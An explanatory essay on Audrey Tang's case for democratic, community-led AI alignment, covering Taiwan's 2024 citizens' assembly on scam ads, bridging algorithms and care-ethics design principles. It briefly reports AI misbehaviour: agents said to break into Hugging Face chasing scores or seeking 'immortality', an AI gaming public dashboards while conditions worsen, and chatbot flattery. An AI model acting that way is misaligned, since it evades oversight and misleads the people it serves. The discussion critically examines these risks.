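# Audrey Tang's view of AI alignment as a collective and democratic task

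## Why Tang says alignment cannot be left to AI companies

Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese programmer and former government minister, argues that the people an AI system affects should decide how it ought to behave and keep the power to correct it. The idea has roots in free software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. By Tang's own account, Tang left school at 14 to go into business, led the first working version of the programming language Perl 6 and became a driving force in g0v ("gov zero"), a community of volunteers who build open-source alternatives to Taiwanese government websites. In 2014, when protesters of the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's legislature, Tang brought live streaming and online consensus-building into the occupation. Tang joined the cabinet in 2016 to oversee digital affairs, became the first head of the digital ministry in 2022 and has been Taiwan's cyber ambassador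 since 2024. In an Oxford lecture in May 2026, Tang (2026) linked the early work to the present argument, saying that free software teaches people to repair what they use and that AI threatens repair when it shuts people out of that process.

Most research on AI alignment is technical, meaning that it uses training, design and testing to make an AI system pursue intended goals and values. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds this work, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the aim as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. Developers train models on people's rankings of rival answers, have models criticise their own output against written principles, and attack the models to find failures. Even when developers specify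 the right objective, a model may learn a different one that led to the same behaviour during training.

These methods all need a target, but far fewer researchers study who picks it than study the methods themselves. *Aligned to who?*, an entry in Shallow Review's review of technical AI safety, estimates that 5 to 15 researchers work on that question full-time.

Tang came to alignment from outside the field, through Plurality, a programme with the economist Glen Weyl for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. The two set out the programme in a book of the same name. Tang says that over 60 people contributed to the book and more than 100 edited it, in the open and with no copyright reserved. The title also suits the Taiwanese word for "digital", which can mean "several", as Tang and Yangtso noted in a public conversation in August 2026.

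### The argument against top-down alignment

In November 2025 Tang (2025), in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, applied this outlook to the AI companies. Tang accepts the usual definition of alignment, that AI systems should act in accordance with human values and intentions. The quarrel is over who says what those values require. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Values conflict, and the right balance depends on the setting. A system that gives priority to free expression may also be easier to use for scams and disinformation, so somebody has to decide which value gives way.
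2. At present a few people in a few private companies decide. They select the training data, set the objectives and define what counts as aligned. They publish general rules but interpret and enforce them in private, and when a model misbehaves they patch it according to their own view of the risk.
3. Societies differ in history, culture and priorities. Nobody has a principled reason to believe that a small group can work out what alignment means for all of them.
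4. Therefore the people who live with these systems need a continuing power to notice what goes wrong and to correct it.

Tang calls that power attentiveness. It is the first of six principles in the 6-Pack of Care, which Tang wrote with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green. The essay uses a Taiwanese citizens' assembly on scam advertisements as its model of attentiveness.

Governments and firms are starting to use AI to draft laws, grade exams, screen welfare claims and summarise public consultations. Tang argues that if a few culturally uniform systems filled these roles, they would begin to determine what a society treats as true and whose experience counts as evidence.

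Tang cites social media as a precedent. In the 2010s, central trust-and-safety teams at the platforms wrote global rules and enforced them with automated filters and human reviewers. In Myanmar, Facebook's systems failed to stem military-run disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya minority. Warning labels and special exemptions did not change the structure, in which a handful of people tried to govern billions of posts across very different cultures. Tang sees a solution in designs such as X's Community Notes, where a correction appears only after users with differing views rate it helpful.

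The Rohingya case shows that central moderation can fail terribly, but it doesn't establish the cause. A company with too few moderators who understood Myanmar would fail in the same way, and it could fix that by hiring more. Tang's argument requires that no central team could have kept up, and the essay asserts this more than it argues for it. The analogy with chatbots is also weak in one respect, because posts on a social network are public, so volunteers can see and annotate a false one, while most exchanges with a chatbot have one human witness. Tang and Yangtso describe managers whose talks with an AI are too private to share, so their colleagues never check the reasoning.

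In the essay, Tang first wants AI companies to publish their specifications and have answers cite the clause they are based on. Laws would then let users move their data to a competitor, as a Utah act already does for social media, and communities would tune their own assistants. Tang concedes that open models make misuse easier and that collective steering might seem to slow progress.

### Three complaints that need different answers

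Tang tends to combine three complaints: AI companies have no right to decide, they don't know enough to decide well, and a fixed objective goes wrong once a capable system optimizes hard for it. These are worth separating because better engineering could address some of them but not others.

Engineering cannot resolve the complaint about legitimacy. Tang told TIME (2023) that public assemblies on AI matter because they mean it is "not just a few engineers in the top labs deciding how it should behave". If a laboratory built a flawless model of what Taiwanese people want and trained its AI on that, the laboratory would still have made the choice, and could make another one next year. In *A Good Enough Ancestor*, testimony to the Canadian Senate, Tang (2026) asks for two things that such a laboratory would not have provided. Affected people should help set the rules before systems harden into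 infrastructure, and appeals must lead to repair through correction, compensation, a change of policy or the retirement of the system. Some people in the industry share the worry. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single chokepoint.

To persuade readers who care only whether a laboratory chooses well, and not who chooses, Tang needs the empirical claim that laboratories lack local knowledge. Tang and Yangtso discuss a model that could push users with psychosis deeper into it. Tang doesn't blame the researchers for missing a harm they had never experienced first-hand, but faults them for responding slowly and for a repair that made the next model feel cold to other users who had valued the old one's empathy. Local needs can differ even within Taiwan. Tang says that assemblies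 in Taipei and Tainan in 2023 produced different specifications for each city, though how much this matters depends on how much the specifications differed.

Much of the knowledge gap is an engineering problem. A company can gather data in more languages, test with more kinds of people and retrain its models for local use. Tang's own example is a technical fix in which someone with Tibetan-language data retrains an open model for Tibetan reporting, using relatively little computing power. A company could do all of this as market research, without giving anyone a vote. But it can't list harms that nobody has suffered yet, so it would still need a way for users to report them after release and a reason to act on the reports.

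The complaint about fixed objectives is an old one in economics and AI, known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises for it. At a workshop in Tokyo in July 2026, Tang (2026) accused the major laboratories of training AI to chase high scores. Tang's example was a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by AI agents that, according to Tang, were only trying to get a top score. A month later Tang gave a different account, in which OpenAI's agents had persuaded one another to seek immortality, which would make the break-in a poor example of score-chasing. Tang's alternative is "alignment to a process rather than alignment to a maximizing score". The participants would keep judging how healthy their relations are, and Tang expects that an agent trying to game those judgments would end up better aligned with them.

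That last step is doubtful. In Plex and Tang, a published dialogue with an alignment researcher who writes as plex, Tang proposes public dashboards that track measures such as polarisation minute by minute. Plex replies that a sufficiently capable AI would learn to keep the dashboard looking good while people's real situation got worse. An AI with preferences of its own could also shape what people ask of it, and Tang agrees that recommendation algorithms arguably do this already. If so, a system can learn to influence the participants' judgments and the November essay's measures of success, which include the speed of bridging notes and the fall in polarisation.

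So this complaint largely restates a problem that technical alignment researchers already work on. Letting people revise the target helps when failures are visible and slow, but it does little when a system is good at hiding its failures. Researchers who fear human extinction from AI are worried about such systems.

### Reverse alignment

If part of the problem is who decides and who can appeal, part of the solution has to lie outside the model. Since the summer of 2026, Tang has discussed this part as "reverse alignment". Weyl, Evans and White (2026) proposed the programme in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay in the magazine Noema, and defined it as the deliberate redesign of institutions, norms, skills and governance so that societies can use AI safely and share the gains.

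Tang is not one of the three authors on the byline, who mention Tang only in the third person, as a co-creator of the Taiwanese consultation platform vTaiwan. According to an editor's note, a coalition of 23 people contributed to the work and supported it. RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl started, gives the number as 27 in *On Reverse Alignment* but as 23 in *Reverse Alignment* (2026), the notice for its August discussion of the essay. A Chinese-language newsletter, *誰來稽核你的 Agent* (2026) ("Who Audits Your Agent"), lists Tang among the coalition's members. Tang therefore seems to be a supporter and perhaps a contributor, but the wording is that of Weyl and his co-authors.

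Weyl and colleagues argue that companies have detailed plans for making AI more capable and alignment researchers have, rightly, worked on its goals, but hardly anyone is paying to prepare courts, schools and labour markets for it. Even a perfectly aligned system, they argue, can do serious harm in a society that isn't ready. They expect three kinds of failure. Firms will reorganise work faster than people can retrain, so the gains won't spread. Text and code will become so easy to produce that nobody can check them all. Governments will gain power to monitor and enforce while safeguards don't improve.

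The evidence is historical, from the American reforms of the Progressive Era to India's digital identity and payment system. The Indian case cuts both ways, as the essay admits: hundreds of millions of people gained access to financial services, while failed identity checks cost some of the poorest their food rations. The authors chose most of these cases because institutions did catch up. That shows redesign can work. It is weaker evidence that redesign is what AI most lacks. From here they derive twelve "grand challenges":

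| Challenge | What Weyl and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Identification | Credentials that prove someone is a real, unique person without revealing who |
| Privacy | Cryptography, and laws to match, that let people disclose one fact and withhold the rest |
| Provenance | Signed records of how a piece of content came about |
| Data value | Payment for the people whose work trains AI, through bodies like those that collect music royalties |
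| Agentic collaboration | Standards of trust that work between AI agents from different companies |
| Communal sensemaking | Feeds that show where communities agree and where they differ |
| Democracy | Continuous public input, with officials trained to carry it into policy |
| Workplace | Flexible teams in place of fixed hierarchies |
| Law and liberties | Audit trails for government use of AI, and legal models that citizens can use to contest decisions |
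| Research | Funding and review that reward work across disciplines |
| Education | Tests of skill both with and without AI, and more precise credentials |
| Labour transition | Portable credentials and training that follows changes in people's tasks |

Nearly all of this work would remain if technical alignment were solved tomorrow. The newsletter's author, a design consultant, objects that the remedies are almost entirely for institutions, and that none of the twelve covers the consent screens, activity logs and appeal buttons people actually use to check an AI. RadicalxChange reports that a minority at the August discussion wanted political organising that doesn't depend on advanced computing.

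Tang uses the term "reverse alignment" more loosely and combatively than Weyl and colleagues, who present it as the neglected partner of ordinary alignment. In a speech in Tokyo, Tang presented it as the better choice, using two biblical images borrowed from an encyclical by Pope Leo. Tang compared ordinary alignment, which tames AI to whatever people value, to the Tower of Babel, a single, brittle structure, and reverse alignment to the wall of Jerusalem, where each community builds its own section and the sections fit together.

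A month later Tang was more practical. Asked in Tang and Yangtso why society couldn't just wait for the market to adjust, Tang answered that British factories harmed children for a generation or two before the law limited their working hours. Tang said that whatever the technology, people need to know how to find out what is happening, where to appeal and how to leave. Tang would let communities experiment freely where mistakes are reversible, but would have developers evaluate a model before release where they aren't, as with biological or cyber weapons. Tang had mocked evaluations in Tokyo, remarking that "evals" spelled backwards is "slave", but Tang's August position includes them, along with a good deal of technical alignment.

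### The companies' reply

AI companies can answer that they already publish their rules and ask the public about them. The rules are set out in a specification or "constitution", a document that describes how a model should behave and that developers use in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes one. A small set of hard rules covers risks such as catastrophe and physical harm, and everything else is a default that users or outside developers may change. OpenAI lets anyone read and reuse the document, and says public feedback led to many revisions. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, the company adopted some changes. OpenAI also grants Tang's opening premise, since it accepts that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends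 heavily on context and value judgments.

This is a substantial answer to the criticism that companies make these decisions behind closed doors, and adjustable defaults partly meet local needs. The November essay praises published specifications, and Tang has acknowledged that both OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to run alignment assemblies, which are structured public deliberations meant to guide AI.

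The specifications let individual users and developers adjust the defaults, but Tang argued in Tokyo that satisfying each person separately can't create the shared language that trust between groups depends on. The public record is also still incomplete. Tang and Yangtso compare AI with ordinary software, where a version number and a digital fingerprint let anyone confirm that two people are running the same program. But a company can change an AI model without changing its name. Tang wants a complete public trail that shows how people's feedback enters the rules, how quickly and in which version the developer fixes a reported fault, and whether the laboratory trained the next model on the revised text.

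OpenAI partly concedes this point, acknowledging that training can lag behind the Model Spec and that its released models don't yet fully follow it. The company has published tests that compare its models' behaviour with each section of the document. Outsiders can use them to check a model's answers against the Spec, but not to establish which text the developer trained it on.

The public still lacks authority over the rules. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a cross-departmental group approves the final version, but the public can only comment. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) makes a similar criticism of Anthropic in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. In January, Anthropic published a 79-page constitution for its model Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Abiri calls the document admirably transparent but denies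 that transparency confers democratic authority. In 2023 Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution. The result overlapped with the company's own by roughly half, and a model trained on it showed less bias on nine measures while performing equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri reads the overlap as 50% divergence, which slightly overstates the disagreement, since a principle missing from one list need not contradict the other. But public input did change the result, and by Abiri's account the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. Lawfare leaves open whether outside examiners will ever get meaningful authority to amend the text. No company has a duty to act on a consultation it chose to hold, and Tang told the Canadian senators that principles will not govern AI without enforceable duties.

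## How citizens' deliberation would set rules for AI

Tang's usual example of a consultation that changed something is an assembly Taiwan held in March 2024. Facebook users there were seeing AI-generated scam advertisements in which Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, seemed to give investment advice in Mandarin. Tang, then digital minister, thought any regulation of content unacceptable in a country that prizes its free internet. So the ministry asked a sample of the public how large platforms should deal with fakes.

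According to *Alignment Assemblies*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the ministry joined the Collective Intelligence Project's programme of the same name in May 2023 to learn what people need from AI and what they fear about it. For the 2024 event, National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses a method called deliberative polling. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them a balanced briefing, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey.

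### Inside the assembly

The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers. Tang told British officials in *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024) that about 170,000 arrived, and 1,760 people, about 1% of those reached, sent back valid answers. From these respondents, the organisers picked a sample that matched the population by gender, age and region. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 447 people attended on 23 March and 436 completed both surveys.

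The 447 participants didn't match Taiwan's population in education or occupation, although Tang describes them as mirroring the whole population, including in those respects. According to *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' report on the event, 88% had a college or graduate degree. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for the national figure of 54%. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, which doesn't correct for education. People who volunteer an afternoon to discuss AI are probably unusual in other ways too.

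The participants met online in rooms of about ten. Software gave each speaker a turn, kept time, encouraged quiet participants and produced a live transcript that people could correct. Tang compares this facilitator to "a glorified chess clock" and offers it as an example of assistive intelligence, meaning AI that supports human judgment. Tang says the one simple rule was that people had to convince the nine others in their room before an idea could leave it. Each group also chose two questions for a panel of experts, who answered them in a session for all the groups.

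A tool called Talk to the City then used language models to group similar opinions in the transcripts, mark the points of division and suggest statements that might bridge them. Tang told the British officials that this used to take senior researchers about a month, and the assembly had its summary the same day. Such a summary determines which remarks officials see, so somebody should check it against the transcripts. Tang objects, however, to having chatbots interview people and then deliberate on their behalf, and in *Communal AI for a Plural World* likens that to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels make a similar complaint about simulated citizens.

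The participants had little say over the agenda. The organisers chose four topics in advance, all about large platforms, and wrote the policy options that the survey would test. Tang defends this by arguing that earlier rounds had already chosen the subject. Delegates at an international summit on democracy had put the integrity of information first, and a later public round in Taiwan had named fraud as a main harm, so the 2024 assembly only had to narrow the subject down. This division of work is sensible, but it means that delegates and volunteers set the agenda for the random sample.

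### Two versions of the result

Tang has retold the story many times, and the retellings differ from one another and from the official record.

| | Tang's accounts | Official and archived records |
|---|---|---|
| The text message | Asked what to do together about deepfake fraud | Invited people to register for an assembly on AI and reliable information |
| Replies | "Thousands" of valid responses; elsewhere, "dozens" signed up | 1,760 valid responses |
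| Rooms | 45 | 44 |
| What left each room | Ideas that had convinced the table | Two questions for the experts |
| Main proposals | Advertiser identity checks, platform liability for losses, slowed connections | Fines, labels, detection tools, suspension of harmful systems, disclosure of algorithms |
| The 85% | Agreed with a final bundle of policies | Agreed with several separate survey statements |

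Details often change when a story is told on stage, and that explains most of this. We know the wording of the text message because someone forwarded it to Cofacts, a Taiwanese service that checks suspicious messages. The attached survey may well have included questions that weren't in the message.

According to Tang, one room wanted every social media advertisement labelled as a probable scam until someone signed for it digitally. Another wanted Facebook to repay the full loss if an unsigned advertisement cost a victim $7 million. A third suggested slowing connections to TikTok's video servers if the company ignored Taiwan's liability rules, so that its competitors would win the advertising. The published survey results contain no question on any of these ideas, so the 85% figure does not measure support for them. The rooms may still have raised them, since the ministry's list of participants'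 concerns includes how to penalise foreign companies and whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules.

Tang may have merged two lists over time. In May 2024, a colleague presented three points of consensus: regulating AI harms, better detection by platforms, and standards for evaluating them. A few minutes later, Tang told the British officials that "three major suggestions" had entered the anti-fraud bill. Those points of consensus are much vaguer than identity checks and liability.

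The first topic of the deliberation was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. In the survey afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. Most respondents evidently endorsed both, so a legislator can't learn from the results what to do when platforms and the government disagree.

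Support also mostly fell during the day. The Japanese note *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している* reports that agreement on the platforms' responsibility dropped by 3.2 points. The big drop was in support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data, which fell from 83% to 56%. Tang's accounts unfortunately leave this out, though it is the best evidence that the deliberation had an effect. Before-and-after figures can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing booklet, but an ordinary poll would have recorded only the 83%. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Tang with the general point that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge a proposal.

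### What the law did and what the assembly did

On 17 April 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs put the participants' concerns to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The ministry reports in *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI* that the companies presented labelling and detection methods that they had already introduced or were about to introduce. Meta and OpenAI also provisionally agreed to let a government centre test their language models, though both the companies' methods and the testing were voluntary.

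Tang says two laws resulted, one in May and one in July. The first appears to be a revision of the rules on electronic signatures. The second is the Anti-Fraud Act, which forbids fraudulent advertisements on online platforms and requires advertisers to disclose deepfakes of people. It also requires large platforms to verify who pays for an advertisement, and a platform that neglects its duties can share liability for victims' losses. So two of the three ideas in Tang's story became law. But the cabinet had already proposed its draft bill by the time the ministry reported on the assembly, and the ministry claimed only that the assembly's results would "correspond to" it.

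Tang wrote in November 2025 that the scam advertisements were gone by that year, and in *Communal AI for a Plural World* that there were "virtually no" fake ones. These claims were too strong for 2025. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in July Taiwan's police described investment scams as still prevalent on social media, and that Meta had removed 26,074 scam advertisements in the second quarter. Nearly half of those advertisements used photographs of prominent business figures, as did the ones that began this case. By September, the Taipei Times (2025) reported, about 60 victims had sought help from an association that was preparing a lawsuit for eight of them over fraudulent Facebook advertisements, though some of those losses may date from earlier.

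Still, the fall is real and very large. Officials scan advertising platforms for suspicious material, and according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, they found 77,484 investment advertisements a week at the 2024 peak and about 388 a week in June 2026. Advertisements impersonating someone fell from 38,139 a week to about 670. These are the government's own counts of what its scanner catches, and scammers may have learned to avoid it. They haven't stopped trying. Meta removed over 3.1 million scam advertisements in Taiwan in the first half of 2026, or about 120,000 a week, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026), while one type of shopping scam rose by 733%. In a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA, 2026), 75% of respondents in Taiwan had encountered a scam within a year.

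It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the assembly, because much of the enforcement was under way before anyone received a text message. Police asked platforms to take down about 50,000 investment advertisements in the second half of 2023, and the ministry began scanning that December (Taipei Times, 2024). Google had verified financial advertisers in Taiwan since 2022, according to BlockTempo (2024). *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, published by the American defence institute DKI APCSS, credits a joint campaign across government agencies, with AI detection and a website where the public could report scams. The rules themselves may also have had an effect. When a Reuters reporter bought scam advertisements to test Meta's defences, Meta's system imposed special restrictions for only a few places, including Taiwan, according to the Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times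 (2025).

The assembly may therefore have played a smaller part, by making the bill hard to oppose. Tang says any legislator who voted against it would have looked "pro-fraud". But opposing the bill would have looked nearly as bad without an assembly, and Tang told the British officials that lawmakers already understood the harm because scammers were impersonating them. Perhaps the assembly made the bill move faster or made it tougher on platforms, but nobody has compared the bill with a similar one that had no assembly behind it.

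The assembly had no power to bind parliament, either, and most governments find it easy to ignore such advice. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, Gordon (2026) draws on nearly two decades of helping American local governments consult residents and finds that officials rarely act on what they collect, since the political benefit comes from holding the meeting. Tang's answer is to make assemblies routine. According to Tang, the ministry now convenes one for every category of AI risk, drawn from the people whom that kind of system harms, and they set the terms on which it may enter Taiwan. Routine assemblies would also help with the agenda, but a minister could still reject their advice.

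Tang, Hélène Landemore and a third co-author argued in Fortune (2023) for a global assembly on AI chosen by lot, alongside local ones. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, now wants such a body to set the speed of AI development, independently of laboratories and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly's judgment, but someone with power over the laboratories would still have to enforce its decisions.

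### Finding common ground by calculation

An assembly of 447 people can talk together, but for larger groups Tang relies on bridging, which ranks statements by their support among people who usually disagree with each other instead of by total support.

Taiwan has used Polis, an open-source consultation tool, for about a decade. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, so they have nothing to gain from provoking people. The software groups participants who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. With two groups of equal size, a statement with 95% support in one and 35% in the other has 65% support overall and scores 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33. A statement with 60% support in each group has less support overall but scores 0.36, so it ranks higher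 on this measure. Tang finds Polis most useful at the start of a process, when nobody yet knows what the disagreements are.

Community Notes on X has to handle a stream of notes and a changing crowd of raters. It therefore fits a statistical model to all their past ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater intercept i(rater) is high for people who find most notes helpful. The two factors f place raters and notes on a scale that the model learns from the ratings alone, without data on party membership. This scale often resembles the political divide between left and right. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept i(note) captures the approval that raters' generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain. X publishes a note when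 i(note) is high enough, with a basic threshold of about 0.40.

Suppose 100 raters judge two notes, giving each a 1 for helpful or a 0 for unhelpful. Eighty raters are on one side (f = +1) and 20 are on the other (f = −1), with μ = 0.30 and all rater intercepts at zero. All 80 on the larger side rate note A helpful, and the other 20 rate it unhelpful. Three quarters of each side rate note B helpful.

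| | Helpful ratings | i(note) | f(note) | Predicted, larger side | Predicted, smaller side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0.00 |
| Note B | 75 of 100 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.30 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.75 | 0.30 + 0.45 − 0 = 0.75 |

A majority vote would choose note A, but under bridging, X shows note B and leaves A hidden. The method's main attraction is that a party can't win by recruiting more of its own supporters. The real model also shrinks its estimates towards zero, so that a few ratings can't get a note shown.

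Requiring agreement between the two sides delays notes and keeps many from being published. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025, from about 40,000 posts, that a note cuts reposts by nearly half once it appears, but by only a little more than a tenth over a post's whole life, because most reposts happen before the note appears. In the same year, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of proposed notes are never published, and that published notes took about two weeks on average to appear, down from over 100 days in 2022. Some of the unpublished notes are bad, but others are presumably accurate notes on subjects where the two sides won't agree.

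Minorities have the most to fear from that. In Myanmar, a note correcting the army's propaganda about the Rohingya would have needed helpful ratings from people inclined to believe the propaganda. Where hostility to a minority is widespread, the model can classify a true statement in its defence as one side's opinion. Bridging finds what opponents can both accept, but a minority's rights sometimes have to be upheld even when opponents can't agree on them. A society that used bridging to set rules for AI would therefore still need courts or some fixed protections.

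### From a public vote to a trained model

A rule for advertisements governs companies, which fear fines. To show that the public can also shape an AI system's own behaviour, Tang cites Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment in public drafting that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project.

The American participants were representative by age, gender, income and geography, according to Tang's article in The Strategist, *The people's AI will strengthen, not scupper, democracy*. They used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and add their own, for a total of 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Some statements set competing priorities for AI, such as putting the needs of marginalised communities first or favouring the common good over individual preferences or rights. The researchers turned statements with broad support across the opinion groups into a constitution and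 trained a model on it. As is standard in such training, the model first criticised its own answers. It then judged pairs of answers by the principles, and the researchers used those judgments to train the final version.

The model was less biased and no less capable, so developers can evidently use the ordinary training process to train a model on public principles without making it worse. This doesn't show that the public wrote better principles in general, because the researchers still selected and reworded the statements, and the tests covered bias and skill more than the hard cases on which people disagree.

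Tang told the British officials that Anthropic trained Claude 3 Opus using a disability rights principle from the public that its own drafters had missed. Tang guesses that none of the drafters was disabled. The principle is a good example of the local knowledge that Tang says laboratories lack, and it came from a fairly cheap online exercise.

Since then, OpenAI has run its own survey, but the laboratories still make the final choice, and participants have no right to know why a company dropped one of their principles.

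The experiment also shows a limit of deliberation. Citizens supplied the principles, but Anthropic's technical method put them into the model, and no vote can settle whether a model has absorbed a principle or only behaves well when tested. The scam advertisements were an easier case because anyone could see them, officials could count them, and a bad rule could be repealed. The blog post *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests separating the jobs that people lump together as AI governance before asking which of them suit an assembly. An assembly seems well suited to deciding who should pay for a fraud or how a chatbot should speak about disability, but not to detecting a hidden goal in a model. Tang agrees on the last point, writing with Green in *6-Pack of Care* that their approach complements the alignment of the most advanced models and "does not solve the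 control problem from inside a frontier model."

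## Assistive AI and models run by communities

Anthropic trained a model on principles from the public but still owned the model. Tang would go further and have communities run their own AI systems. Tang calls these systems assistive intelligence because, unlike most chatbots, they would support people's judgment and relationships and take direction from the community that uses them.

Tang's simplest example, discussed with Green in a podcast, is an AI that could do all of a pupil's homework. Tang calls it powerful but not competent, because a good teacher works at the pupil's speed and introduces the pupil to other people to learn with. Tang's general test is whether people who use an AI end up with more human relationships or fewer. Tang says social media feeds fail this test because they maximise the time people spend on them and so show whatever keeps people arguing.

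Tang attributes chatbots' flattery to training on individuals' rankings of competing answers. People tend to give lower rankings to answers that correct them, so the models learned to agree. Tang wants feedback to come instead from the community around a person, including family and helpers. That would work when those people disagree with the user, but a like-minded group can enjoy flattery as much as an individual can.

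A "human in the loop" usually means a person who approves a machine's decisions. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, Tang reversed the phrase and asked for "AI in the loop of humanity". People would already be deliberating, and AI would help them hear more voices, as the software did at the 2024 assembly. People set the task in this arrangement, but they can still give up much of their own judgment, for example when a minister reads only the AI's summary.

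### The 6-Pack of Care

Civic AI turns this outlook into six design principles. Tang and Green draw them from care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. In 1990 Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto divided care into four phases, and Tronto later added a fifth. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* matches the first five principles to these phases.

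| Principle | Phase of care | What people should ask of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Caring about | What do those closest to the problem see that institutions miss? |
| Responsibility | Taking care of | Who is accountable, and what happens if they fail? |
| Competence | Care-giving | Does the system work in practice, and does it fail safely? |
| Responsiveness | Care-receiving | Can affected people contest a result and force a repair? |
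| Solidarity | Caring with | Does the market reward cooperation and let people leave? |
| Symbiosis | Tang and Green's addition | Does the system stay local and stop when the need ends? |

Tang thinks care ethics suits AI because it assumes unequal power from the start. A gardener, for example, acts far faster than plants grow, but a good one works at the garden's pace. Others had already applied the theory to machines. In 2013, for instance, Aimee van Wynsberghe used its four phases as a framework for designing care robots. Tang and Green call a principle in their own version "decoration" if it doesn't change who can object, who must answer or what follows a failure. The principles bind the institution that runs the machine, so the machine doesn't have to feel anything.

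### A kami in a care home

Tang calls a small AI system with one local task a kami, after the spirits of particular places in Japanese tradition. The word also stands for Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence.

The care home example below is invented, but its central fault is real. In the podcast, Green describes a helper who asked an AI how to get someone up after a fall at home. The AI told the helper to call an ambulance, but none was available because of a shortage.

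1. **Noticing a need.** Night staff say they can't quickly find out how each resident likes to be helped, because the details are buried in long care plans. Residents say they don't want a machine to keep them company in place of a person. The home gives the kami a single job, which is to answer staff questions from the care plans and the home's own guidance.
2. **Assigning responsibility.** A written agreement makes the deputy manager answerable for the kami, sets a deadline for replies to complaints, and forbids the home to cut night staff because of it.
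3. **Testing.** Staff and families write questions along with the answers they would accept. They try the kami on past cases for a month before anyone relies on it.
4. **Hearing a complaint.** A resident slips but isn't hurt. The kami tells the carer to call an ambulance, and the resident spends four hours on the floor. The resident complains.
5. **Repairing the fault.** A nurse writes new guidance on how to check for injury and when to use a lifting cushion. The home apologises, adds the case to its tests so that a later version can't bring the fault back unnoticed, and sends the test to other homes.
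6. **Shutting down.** Two years later a new records system puts the same details on one screen. The deputy manager deletes the kami and its copies of the care plans, as the agreement requires.

The repair depended on a nurse, because a vote could not establish when it is safe to lift someone. Relying on a complaint is the weakest part of the process, since a resident with dementia may never make one. Green also worries that care providers will send a carer once a day instead of twice because an AI is there. Testing the kami's answers would not reveal that reduction in care, so the promise about staffing matters as much as any technical measure.

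Some parts of this exist. Green's institute built Dedicate, an assistant for family carers in England. It answers from material that care organisations supply and declines questions that material doesn't cover. When Tang asked it what equipment to bring to a podcast, it replied that it didn't know.

Tang also runs a kami with Tenzin Yangtso, on hardware the two of them hold. They filled it with their writing and unfinished arguments, and Tang describes using it on a flight with no internet connection. According to DemocracyNext's *Democracy Needs AI That Listens*, such a system starts with a specialised Nvidia computer or a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, which the organisation calls a significant investment. By July 2026, *Kami* (Tang, 2026) described a cheaper design for a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The kami's memory, rules and record of sources stay on the laptop, but the language model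 may run on a company's servers under a promise to retain no data. This makes a kami affordable but partly departs from the original idea, since a community can't inspect those servers.

Tang prepared that July talk with a kami under the house rule "No source, no sentence". The talk describes the 2024 assembly more accurately than Tang's earlier accounts, and even mentions the drop in support for algorithm disclosure. This suggests the rule helps, though Tang could have checked the figures without a kami.

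### Written rules and a real model

Communities can adapt a model to their needs mainly by giving it documents and rules to read each time it answers, or by training it further on local data. Further training requires an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the numerical parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. For either method, Tang and Green would keep the transcripts of an assembly as well as its votes, because participants often back a principle while warning about how someone might apply it, and votes alone don't record those warnings.

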